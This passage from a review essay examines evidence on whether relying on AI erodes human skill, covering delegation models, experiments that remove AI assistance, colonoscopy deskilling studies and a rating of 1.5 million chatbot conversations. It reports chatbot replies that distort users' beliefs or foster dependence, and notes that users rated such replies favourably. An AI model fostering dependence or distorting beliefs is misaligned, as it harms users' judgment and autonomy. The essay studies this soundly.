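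A more basic problem is that the PISA test uses only the first equation. It takes internet use from outside data, so it can't show whether people delegate more as their skill falls, which is what creates the trap. Even if the model fit the data perfectly, scores might still recover as soon as pupils put their phones away. Park and colleagues say that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold or the two stable states, which remain hypotheses.

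### Calculators and the missing number

Park and colleagues claim that the same equations explain why calculators are safe, why the Roman slave economy was not, and why AI may not be. Their explanation relies on "scope", the share of mental work that a technology can take over, but scope does not appear in either of the printed equations. They set it at 0.01 for calculators, 0.60 for Roman slavery and 0.80 for AI in 2030, and call these rough estimates.

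Without it, the equations give the wrong result for calculators. A calculator does arithmetic at least as well as any expert, so K is 1. At that level the independent state is no longer stable, and people should end up delegating all arithmetic and forgetting how to do it. But the studies that Voinea and colleagues reviewed found that pupils who practised with calculators did no worse without them. This may well be because schools went on teaching arithmetic by hand, which is a form of reserved practice. If so, that teaching protected the skill, rather than the narrowness of the calculator.

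If arithmetic is less than 1% of the thinking people do, losing all of it would barely lower their average skill. This narrow scope is a fairly good reason not to mind the loss, but it doesn't explain why the loss never happened.

### The permanent trap

In these equations the dependent state is stable whenever the AI's ability, K, is positive. Even if K were 0.05, meaning the AI fails at nearly everything, a group that had lost all its skill would still find the AI slightly better than itself and keep using it. Real people would complain, hire someone competent or look for another product, but the model includes no way to check the AI's work, object to it or change provider. The model covers retained expertise but little else of what makes dependence ordinary or disempowering.

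Even its account of expertise is limited, because it reports only an average. An average skill of 0.16 could mean that everyone is nearly helpless, or that about one person in six is an expert and the rest know nothing. In the second case, the experts could check the AI's work and teach others.

The claim that recovery takes centuries doesn't follow from the equations either. The paper says that people who start from no skill, with no AI at all, would need about 2,000 time units to reach a skill of 0.5. With the paper's own settings (*a* = 0.05, *e* = 0.01), solving the first equation gives

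time = ln(102) ÷ 0.0505 ≈ 92 units

Recovery is very slow at first but speeds up as people gain some skill to build on. Another part of the same paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units. With the paper's forgetting rate of 0.03, skill takes about 92 units to fall from 0.80 to 0.05 under complete delegation. In this model, people can regain a skill in roughly the time it takes to lose it if they stop using the AI, but they never choose to stop.

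### When delegating becomes worse than never having used AI

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, reach a similar picture by proof, and with fewer influences at work. Their model follows a single learner who repeats the same kind of task and notices whether the AI or unaided work gets better results. There is no pressure from other people. With the same letters as before, delegation grows whenever the AI's expected error is smaller than the learner's:

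dD/dt = κD(1 − D)[(1 − H)² − (1 − K)²]

Here κ is how quickly the learner adjusts. Skill again grows with practice and fades with delegation, at a strength set by Δ. A learner who delegates a fixed share of the work provably ends up at a single level of skill. If delegation instead responds to results, there are two possible outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with complete delegation.

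Their boundary is easy to calculate for a learner who is exactly as good as the AI. Such a learner is heading for dependence if they delegate more than

(1 − K) ÷ (1 − K + ΔK)

With Δ = 2, the limit is 33% when the AI's ability is 0.5 and only 11% when it is 0.8. Beginners are worse off because even modest delegation is enough to take them across the boundary. Both results suggest that when someone starts using AI matters a great deal, and that a tool that is safe for a trained accountant could be bad for someone just starting to learn accounting.

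Huang and Vishnoi also compare the learner with an identical one who never uses AI. The AI user may do better at first if the AI is more able than the learner. But after some finite time, which they call the final crossing time, the AI user does worse and never catches up. This is because the learner without AI keeps practising, approaches perfect skill and eventually overtakes the AI. From then on, the AI user could have done every delegated task better themselves if they had practised.

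The crossing comes no later than the moment when the learner without AI overtakes it. In the model that learner improves at the rate H(1 − H)², so one can work out the moment for a starting skill of 0.4:

| AI's ability | Latest crossing time, in model units |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.7 |
| 0.80 | 5.1 |
| 0.95 | 21.7 |
| 0.99 | 103 |

A better AI can therefore hide the harm for much longer, and it also reduces the harm, at least as measured by results. A wholly dependent learner performs at exactly the AI's level, so with an AI at 0.99 the eventual loss is one point in a hundred. If the AI is better than any person could become, as a calculator is at long multiplication, its user could lose all skill and still always get better results than someone working without it. Comparing results would then never reveal the dependence, which would show up only when the AI was unavailable or when someone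 had to decide whether it was wrong.

The crossing also happens to learners who end up fully skilled. They fall behind for a while because they practised less, then catch up. So a study that found AI users behind after a year would not show that they were trapped.

Huang and Vishnoi try several changes to their assumptions. The most important one lets people learn from the AI's answers as well as from their own practice, which raises the lowest level of skill above zero. If learning from the answers is as strong as the fading of skill, and the AI's ability is 0.8, a person who delegates everything keeps a skill of 0.4. Skill still settles at one of two levels, but the lower one is much less alarming and might be enough for the person to notice a bad mistake.

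### More than one skill

Both models reduce a person's ability to one number, so they can't represent someone who gets worse at drafting and better at checking drafts. Park and colleagues try a version with two skills, in which people spend the time AI saves them on the skill it hasn't taken over. Total skill rises slightly, but only while the AI is good at just one of the skills, and both skills collapse when it becomes good at the other.

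Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, divides capability into execution, oversight, exploration and problem framing. Delegation might give someone less practice at execution but make them a better supervisor. Suppose an auditor's execution falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and their oversight rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The average of the two falls, which is a loss in the simpler models, but the auditor may now be better able to control the AI.

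Heydari assumes that delegation can do this and doesn't derive it. The paper's worked example can't settle the matter, because its specialists keep their skills indefinitely even if they never review anything. It therefore leaves out the danger that the other two models are about. The example describes an organisation with three stages of work, each done by an AI with a human specialist who can review it, and enough time for one review per period. Reviewing can make the specialist better at correcting errors, and the corrections can improve the AI. Choosing the stage where a review helps most yields about 11% more completed work than choosing at random. A simple rule that picks the stage where the AI is least accurate, and breaks ties in favour of the better specialist, does almost as well and is useful when expert time is scarce.

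The framework adds a distinction that they lack, between losing the ability to check and losing the motivation. As an AI makes fewer errors, each check is less likely to find one, so people may sensibly check less often even though they still can. Rewarding people for finding errors could quickly solve that problem, but it wouldn't help people who can no longer recognise errors and need retraining. People who rarely check for long enough may also lose the ability to do it.

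Skill can also belong to a society more than to any of its members. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) describes a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which the stock of shared knowledge can fall to a low level and stay there, because people who get answers from AI stop contributing what they would have learned.

### Assumed traps and measurable ones

The models make skill loss hard to reverse in two ways. In the first two models, people who have become worse at the work keep choosing the AI. The other way is to assume that relearning itself breaks down. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) shows that whether people can recover depends on this assumption. It models people's capacity to adapt to new problems, which they rebuild at a rate set partly by their present capacity raised to a power, γ. If γ is greater than 1, people with little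 capacity left rebuild it disproportionately slowly, perhaps because their mentors and routines have gone too. Below a certain point they never recover, even after the AI is taken away. If γ is between 0 and 1, they recover smoothly. The equation for skill in *The enrichment paradox*, without its small *e*, is the borderline case where γ equals 1.

Even with γ = 2, the trap can be small. With Battu's illustrative settings, people recover unaided once the AI is gone, unless their capacity has fallen below about 5% of its maximum. If the AI encourages people to explore, for example by offering rival hypotheses for them to test, using it increases their capacity.

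We can't tell from mathematical models whether AI causes irreversible skill loss. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, call such loss a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question. Their equations can produce decline, improvement or endless oscillation, depending on the settings.

The models of Park and of Huang and their colleagues also assume that there is no middle ground. In them, no one can settle into delegating a third of their work and stay reasonably good at it, although many people use calculators in roughly this way. Delegation keeps growing as long as the AI is ahead. In an actual office, rules, costs, habit or enjoyment of the work may stop that growth much sooner. Usage records could show whether delegation levels off, and at what share of the work.

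Researchers could also measure whether people delegate more because their skill has fallen. Huang and Vishnoi propose recording the share of tasks that learners delegate and measuring their skill on randomly chosen tasks without AI. The tasks are chosen randomly because people tend to do the ones they find easy themselves and delegate the rest. The evidence would count against their theory if early reliance made no difference to later skill among learners who started equally able, or if a better AI didn't make learners dependent at a lower level of delegation. So far they have demonstrated the method only on invented data.

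To measure relearning, Heydari recommends relearning curves, which track how quickly performance returns and what that requires. To estimate anything like γ, researchers would need these curves for people who had lost different amounts of skill. If those who had lost the most made hardly any progress for months, that would be evidence for a trap like Battu's. A single test on the day people lose access to the AI can't distinguish such a trap from ordinary rustiness.

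An experiment could distinguish the two kinds of trap. After a year of working with AI, a randomly chosen half of the staff would lose access to it for six months, while the other half could use it as much or as little as they liked. If only the first half recovered their skills, the obstacle would be people's choices, and reserving some work for practice without AI or limiting delegation should work. If neither half recovered, the organisation would have to find teachers while some people still had the skill to teach.

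## Experiments that take the AI away

In experiments on AI and skill, researchers usually assign participants at random to practise with or without AI, then take the AI away and give everyone the same test. This can show whether practising with AI leaves people worse at a task than practising without it. Most of these experiments last under an hour, so they can't show whether people who lose a skill later regain it.

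Because researchers assign the AI at random, the difference between the two groups' unaided scores (U − C in the earlier notation) is a fair estimate of how using it changed people.

In a simple before-and-after test, changes that would have happened anyway can look like effects of AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen on 375 people with firm misconceptions about psychology. Some talked with an AI that corrected the misconception, and others had a neutral conversation. Over the next two months, belief in the misconception fell by about 10 points out of 100 in the neutral group, although nobody had tried to change their minds. In a before-and-after study, that fall would have looked like an effect of the neutral conversation. A well-known study of doctors who lost AI support during colonoscopies has the same weakness.

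### Learning to code with an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write the programs, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

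The AI users scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did about as well as the 23rd-lowest person in a group of 100 who worked without AI. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The paper reports the difference as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without.

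The AI users didn't gain much speed in return, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time, and none of the AI users did.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask people to find out why a program fails. Someone who supervises AI-written code needs this skill more than the ability to remember a command. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

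How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Twelve participants relied on it to write or repair their code and averaged below 40% on the quiz. Seven others asked it only about concepts and averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. But these people chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to cause a bigger loss than their chat assistant did, because agents don't require people to think up detailed questions.

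The researchers also had trouble keeping AI out of the comparison group. In two pilot studies on one crowdworking site, 35% and then about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. For the main study, they changed sites and checked screen recordings. In online experiments that only ask people not to use AI, some of the comparison group may therefore be using it.

### Giving up sooner

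Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. The AI group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model every solution beforehand, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone faced three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

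| Task | People analysed | Solved: AI group, control | Gap in standard deviations (95% interval) | Skipped: AI group, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.69) | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71%, 77% | 0.20 (0.03 to 0.36) | 10%, 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76%, 89% | 0.42 (0.11 to 0.73) | 8%, 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but an AI user who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. The rule excluded 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they screened people with a test before anyone had AI. The two groups then lost similar numbers, and the gap in problems solved fell from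 17 percentage points to 6.

The evidence on giving up is also weaker than the title suggests. In the larger fractions experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.239). The difference was clearer for reading, where the researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip.

In that larger experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't establish a cause. People who had access to the AI but said they never used it solved 89%, while the control group, which had no AI, solved 77%. These two groups had practised in much the same way, so the people who ignored the AI were probably abler or more determined. The people who asked for answers may have differed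 too, even though all the groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand.

Skipping problems may not show that someone has become less persistent in general. People were paid the same however many problems they solved, and someone who has just watched a machine do fractions in seconds may see little point in doing three more by hand. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take. They tested everyone immediately afterward, so they can't tell whether the effect lasts or builds up over years of use.

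### Expecting help that doesn't come

Losing access to AI can hurt performance even when people have had hardly any time for their skills to decline. In a laboratory experiment at a university in the American Midwest, 71 undergraduates did timed reasoning and writing tasks. Some had ChatGPT throughout and some never expected it. The rest expected ChatGPT, but the researchers cut it off and blamed a computer fault. These students wrote less and took longer than those who had never expected help.

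Perhaps they had planned their work around ChatGPT, or were annoyed. Either reaction could also have lowered the scores of Liu and colleagues' AI users, who lost their assistant just before the test. In the second fractions experiment, the control group lost a sidebar too, but it contained only solutions they had already seen, so losing it was much less disappointing. A test announced in advance and given a day later would come closer to measuring skill alone.

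The Midwestern researchers then offered the students a chance to improve their answers with an "advanced" AI, which secretly gave wrong ones. The students who had lost ChatGPT were more likely to replace their own answers with the AI's wrong ones, even though the recent failure might have made them warier of AI. These results are preliminary, with only about 24 students in each group. If they hold up, a benefits office should watch for bad decisions just after an outage ends.

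### A second look at the school trial

The best-known trial of this kind used GPT-4, so it is already somewhat dated. In the study, published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school mathematics classes an assistant that supplied full answers. Others got a tutor that gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld the answers. The assistant raised practice scores by about 14 percentage points and the tutor raised them by 36. Minutes later, everyone took an exam without AI. The classes that had used the assistant scored about 5 points lower than classes that had never had AI, which the researchers reported as a 17% drop. The classes that had used the tutor scored about the same as those without AI.

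In October 2026, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reproduced these figures from the published data but questioned their certainty. The data contain 2,848 results, but Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classrooms to the groups, and there were only 44. Pupils in the same room share a teacher and influence one another, so testing more of them adds less information than testing more classrooms would. The standard correction for this can overstate certainty when classrooms are few and unevenly spread. Six of the 13 classrooms with the open assistant had teachers who taught no classes in the other groups, so nobody could compare those teachers' classes with and without it.

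Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues used two methods designed for small numbers of classrooms. The p-value for the exam loss rose from 0.020 to 0.112 with one method and to 0.104 with the other. The 95% interval now runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 1.5.

The open assistant may still have harmed learning. The best estimate is still a loss of about 5 points, and the reanalysis changes only how easily chance could have produced it. However, the estimate shrinks to 2 points without an adjustment for differences between teachers. The tutor's advantage over the open assistant on the exam is also no longer statistically significant, so the trial gives only weak support to the popular idea that withholding answers protects learning.

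The practice gains held up in every check. Pupils with the tutor scored 36 points higher in practice, but the exam results rule out a lasting benefit of more than about 3 points. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have badly overestimated how much these pupils had learned.

### When practising with AI helps

AI can also make people better at working without it. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more". Some then practised on a cover letter with an AI tool that rewrote it according to the principles. Others practised alone or not at all. When everyone rewrote a new letter without AI, those who had used the tool outscored those who had practised alone by 0.38 standard deviations (p < 0.001). The next day their lead was 0.41. They had typed only about a quarter as much during practice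 as those who practised alone. Most of the people Lira and colleagues asked to predict the result got it wrong.

People seem to have learned from the tool's examples. In a later experiment, people who only looked at a letter the tool had revised improved as much as people who practised with it. In another, with 2,997 participants, practising with the tool worked slightly better than getting personal feedback from professional editors. The scores measured how well letters followed the five principles, which the tool was built to demonstrate. The difference was smaller when judges simply chose which applicant they would rather interview. They chose the tool's users 54% of the time, against 50% for people who had practised alone, and favoured the tool's users and the people who got editors' feedback equally.

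In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that ordinary ChatGPT helped students learn. They gave 210 students at an American college 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and 0.27 higher a week later. They had mostly asked it to explain difficult ideas, and only 16% had used it to draft text. However, the students with AI access also broke the test rules more often, and if any of them looked up answers, their scores would overstate how much the AI had helped them learn.

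Two differences may explain why these results don't match those for coding and fractions. A good cover letter shows what to do in the next one, but the answer to one fraction problem doesn't help much with solving another. The comparison groups also had different opportunities to learn. Lira and colleagues' participants who practised alone got no feedback, and a day later they wrote no better than people who hadn't practised. Liu and colleagues showed their control group the correct solution after every mistake, and a programmer's mistakes produce error messages. So people who practise with AI may learn more than those who practise without feedback, but less than those who get feedback. The comparison with professional editors doesn't fit this explanation, because the editors gave expert feedback and the AI tool still did slightly better.

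The AI tutor in Bastani and colleagues' trial made no detectable difference to exam scores, but a longer trial in Sierra Leone found a benefit. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial, which covered 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Half the classes used Google's Gemini in about half their lessons for eight weeks, while the rest kept their regular classwork. The classes with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more (p = 0.029). The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.49, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Dropout is unlikely to be a serious problem, since the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials in economics, lists 1,637 pupils at the final tests. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries, a figure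 that is high partly because pupils there usually learn little in a year.

The two trials are hard to compare. Bastani and colleagues tested pupils minutes after they had practised, while the Sierra Leone trial measured progress over eight weeks of lessons. The tutors differed too, so these results can't show which features make an AI tutor effective.

### Learning the AI's mistakes

Trainees can pick up a new fault from AI. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, asked 86 medical students to diagnose an invented disease by judging which of two colours was more common in pictures of cells. Half saw advice from a simulated AI that was right in 50 of 60 cases but always wrong about one type of case, in which dark cells made up 40% of the sample.

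The students then worked without advice. Those who had seen the AI's advice got 26% of this type of case wrong, compared with 1% for the others. When a sample contained equal numbers of both colours, so that no answer was correct, the students who had seen the advice gave the answer matching the AI's bias 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the others. On the remaining cases, they made very slightly fewer mistakes than the other group. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that students may have unconsciously moved the point at which they switched from one diagnosis to the other, which alone could explain the whole pattern.

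This is a clear case of what medical writers call mis-skilling. It is also a failure of monitoring, since the students knew the rule and could see the cells. Those who made the most mistakes tended to rate the AI as the most helpful, so a hospital that surveyed its trainees could have mistaken a misleading AI for a helpful one. However, the task was artificial, and nobody told the students whether their answers were right, whereas supervisors correct at least some of real trainees' mistakes.

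*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) had already reported the effect in three experiments, two of them with people recruited online from several countries. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) then tested whether warnings could prevent it. Students were less likely to absorb the bias if they read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than if they read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors also helped, but people who had read it and used the AI still made more mistakes than people who had worked without AI. The EU's AI Act expects human overseers to stay aware of their tendency to over-trust a system, but these experiments suggest that awareness solves only part of the problem.

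Immediate feedback on each case might do more, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente in which 221 people practised diagnosis with AI support. Some of the later unaided cases depended on a rule that nobody had explained. People who had received feedback got 56% of these right, against 48% for those who had received only the AI's advice. But the correct answer in all these cases was "positive", so feedback may simply have made people say "positive" more often. The feedback group did worse on the other cases, and overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups.

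### Particular skills and basic abilities

None of these findings shows that AI makes people less intelligent. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues expect people to lose skills they hand over entirely, because people acquire and keep skills through practice. They are less worried about basic abilities such as working memory and attention, which people use in almost everything they do.

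People who do brain training get better at the memory exercises they practise but hardly improve at anything else, which suggests that basic abilities are difficult to change. Cash and colleagues use this as their main evidence that handing work to AI may not change those abilities much either. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because an ability could be hard to raise and still decline with disuse. An athlete in peak condition, for example, gains little from extra training but weakens after a month in bed.

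Cash and colleagues note that going to school does seem to raise basic abilities modestly, so they leave open whether years of relying on AI would affect children differently from adults. A 15-minute experiment can't settle this, and the ones described here didn't test general memory or attention.

If Cash and colleagues are right, people who lose a skill to AI should still be able to relearn it. They would need time and someone to teach them, and an organisation that had let its experts go might lack both.

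### Doing the task, checking the AI and replacing it

Most of these experiments measure whether people can do a task themselves, which bears directly on whether an organisation could keep working through an outage. This is less informative about whether people can monitor an AI system, because someone who drafts badly might still be good at spotting a bad draft. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closer to measuring that, but they tested whether developers understood Trio and didn't require them to find mistakes in the assistant's own work. Vicente and colleagues, and the researchers who cut off ChatGPT, did observe whether people accepted wrong advice.

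None of the experiments let participants contest the AI's output and have it corrected, or asked them to find and set up a replacement. Researchers could add both without much difficulty. After participants had used an assistant for a few weeks, researchers could plant errors in some of its work and have participants write objections. An independent reviewer would judge whether the objections were good enough to act on. Participants could then switch to an unfamiliar assistant, or to none, while the researchers timed how long they took to return to their usual standard.

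These experiments also don't test the trap in the mathematical models, where people delegate more because their skill has fallen. The researchers decided when AI was available, so participants who scored badly without it couldn't go back to using it permanently.

Running the same tests for longer would help but wouldn't be enough. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments can measure whether people are learning, but not across the millions who now use AI. Companies' usage data cover those millions but mainly show people applying skills they already have. Both kinds of evidence could look reassuring even while a society was failing to produce its next generation of experts.

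### Would a calculator do the same?

Suppose Liu and colleagues had let people use a calculator that handles fractions for a dozen problems, then taken it away without warning. The calculator group would probably have done worse on the last three problems too, because they would have had less practice than the control group and some would have resented going back to pencil and paper. Few people would conclude from that result that calculators are disempowering.

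The calculator studies that Voinea and colleagues reviewed support this caution. They found no general loss of skill in schools that mostly kept teaching arithmetic by hand, so a drop after 15 minutes doesn't predict a drop after years of schooling, as long as the lessons continue. Liu and colleagues reply that even if a machine can do fractions, pupils still need them to learn algebra. That is a good argument for keeping the lessons, and it applies to calculators as much as to AI.

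Researchers could test the comparison by adding a calculator group to the fractions experiment. If that group did as badly as the AI group, the likely causes would be missed practice and the sudden loss of help, which can also occur with many ordinary tools. If the AI group did worse, the cause would probably be something specific to AI, such as how easily people can hand over the whole problem without even typing it in.

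A calculator couldn't replace the AI in the reading experiment because it can't interpret a passage. It is also unlikely to pass on a bias, as the AI did to the medical students, because a working calculator doesn't lean towards one answer in close cases.

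## Field studies, usage records and surveys

Most experiments that take AI away last less than an hour, while people who depend on AI at work may use it for years. Field studies follow people in real jobs for longer, but researchers usually can't decide who gets the AI, so they have more trouble identifying what caused a change. The best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths called polyps.

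### Polish doctors on the days without AI

At the end of 2021, four Polish endoscopy centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined how well the doctors then performed without it. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. When doctors find more adenomas, fewer of their patients later develop bowel cancer.

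*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795) in the three months before AI software arrived. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

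Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so another change between the two periods may explain the lower detection. The review mentions long-term trends, the season and a different mix of patients. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors (an odds ratio of 0.69, where 1 would mean no difference), but they couldn't adjust for factors the centres didn't record. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed to the workload. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI, and hurried doctors might miss more adenomas regardless of the software.

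The result is probably also less certain than it looks. The 95% interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, matches the one you get by treating all 1,443 colonoscopies as independent. Only 19 doctors did them, so a few doctors performing unusually badly that winter could move the average. The school trial by Bastani and colleagues had the same problem because its pupils were grouped in classrooms.

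Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have forgotten how to find polyps. They were still using the software for other patients and may have got used to its help. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites eye-tracking research by Troya and colleagues, which found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the AI was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for the software's mark may search less widely without it. Like a loss of skill, this would endanger patients, but people can often change a habit faster than they can relearn a skill.

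### Norwegian doctors after giving the software up

Pedersen and colleagues studied what happens when doctors stop using AI altogether. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies before getting similar software, 100 with it and 100 after they stopped using it. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require laboratory results.

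| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may fade when doctors stop using the software.

I would be cautious about treating this as a refutation.

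The data for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may not have relied on it much. Some participants found its alert sound disturbing. The trial didn't test unaided work during the AI phase, so it can't show that a loss appeared and then went away.

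The seven less experienced doctors did their first-phase and last-phase colonoscopies about 17 months apart on average, and without AI they might have improved over that time. A steady detection rate could therefore mean that they failed to gain skill. Pedersen and colleagues found no clear effect of time in their data, but time and phase advanced together, so their effects are hard to separate. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

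Two other studies offer evidence against deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues describe work by Okumura and colleagues, who tracked unaided colonoscopies for three years after AI was introduced. Detection held steady, and doctors who were already good at it improved faster, though over three years they may have improved for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained conventionally, and reports that the AI-trained group did better in later colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could explain the difference.

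None of this work repeats the Polish study with a proper comparison group. Researchers could do so by introducing the software first at randomly chosen centres and tracking unaided detection at all of them. The centres still waiting for the software would show how much season and workload affect detection.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Companies that run chatbots hold records on far more people than any hospital study could recruit. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models do the reading. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments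 or actions. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make such harm more likely, including "reliance and dependency", which has four levels:

| Level | Meaning | Example from the rating guide |
|---|---|---|
| None | AI is one tool among many, and the user functions normally without it | An employee prepares for a performance review |
| Mild | The user checks habitually or feels uneasy without AI, but copes | A medical student feels odd studying alone |
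| Moderate | The user has difficulty functioning without AI and takes many problems to it | A parent consults it after every row with a teenage daughter, instead of working things out with a partner |
| Severe | The user says they can't function without AI, and other support has largely collapsed | Someone asks whether to get out of bed, what to wear and what to eat |

The model rated 3,850 conversations, roughly 1 in 390, as moderate or severe. It rated more than 1 in 10,000 as severe. In about a quarter of the 3,850, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected.

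These rates are shares of conversations. The share of users with serious reliance could be quite different, because someone who opens the chatbot 30 times a day is far more likely to appear in the sample than someone who opens it once a week.

The ratings are also approximate. To check them, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level isn't very demanding on a four-level scale. A "mild" rating in place of "moderate" meets that standard, although the line between them determines whether a conversation is among the 3,850. In a separate check, the small model discarded about 9% of the conversations that had a moderate or severe amplifying factor.

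The guide's criteria include what happens when the AI is unavailable, which is a good test of dependence. But the guide excludes extensive use for coding, research or learning unless the user is emotionally dependent. A programmer who could no longer write code alone, and never mentioned it, would be rated "none", if the conversation passed the screening at all. The scale can identify people in distress, but it would largely miss an unreported loss of expertise across a profession such as software development, which accounted for about 40% of conversations.

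### Rising rates and satisfied users

Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in about 560,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, especially after May 2025. Reliance also rose, but less than vulnerability, which covers users in crisis or under severe stress.

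Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025 can't fully explain the increase, which unfolded over months. People may have become more willing to tell a chatbot about their troubles. The mix of people leaving feedback may also have changed, because better models give programmers fewer broken programs to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback. But this shift can't fully explain the increase either, since the rates also rose within personal topics. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

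Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions. This result doesn't cover the reliance scale. Approval was higher than average when users had apparently come to believe something false, but lower when they had apparently acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. A company that judged its product by these ratings could therefore notice the regretted messages but would miss the false beliefs. Ratings from the medical students misled by a simulated AI also failed to reveal that they had been misled.

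Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training a model on such preferences makes disempowering answers more common. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then selected among them using a preference model, a system that scores replies during training. Selecting the highest-scoring replies barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. This kind of training may not cause the problem, but it doesn't reliably correct it.

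Records of conversations with an AI don't show whether anyone has lost an ability. A user who writes "I can't answer emails without you" may have lost the skill, never had it, or be exaggerating. A single conversation can't show which, because it contains no unaided work to compare. A year of one user's conversations could show them handing over simpler and simpler tasks, but they might just be busier than before.

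### Italy without ChatGPT

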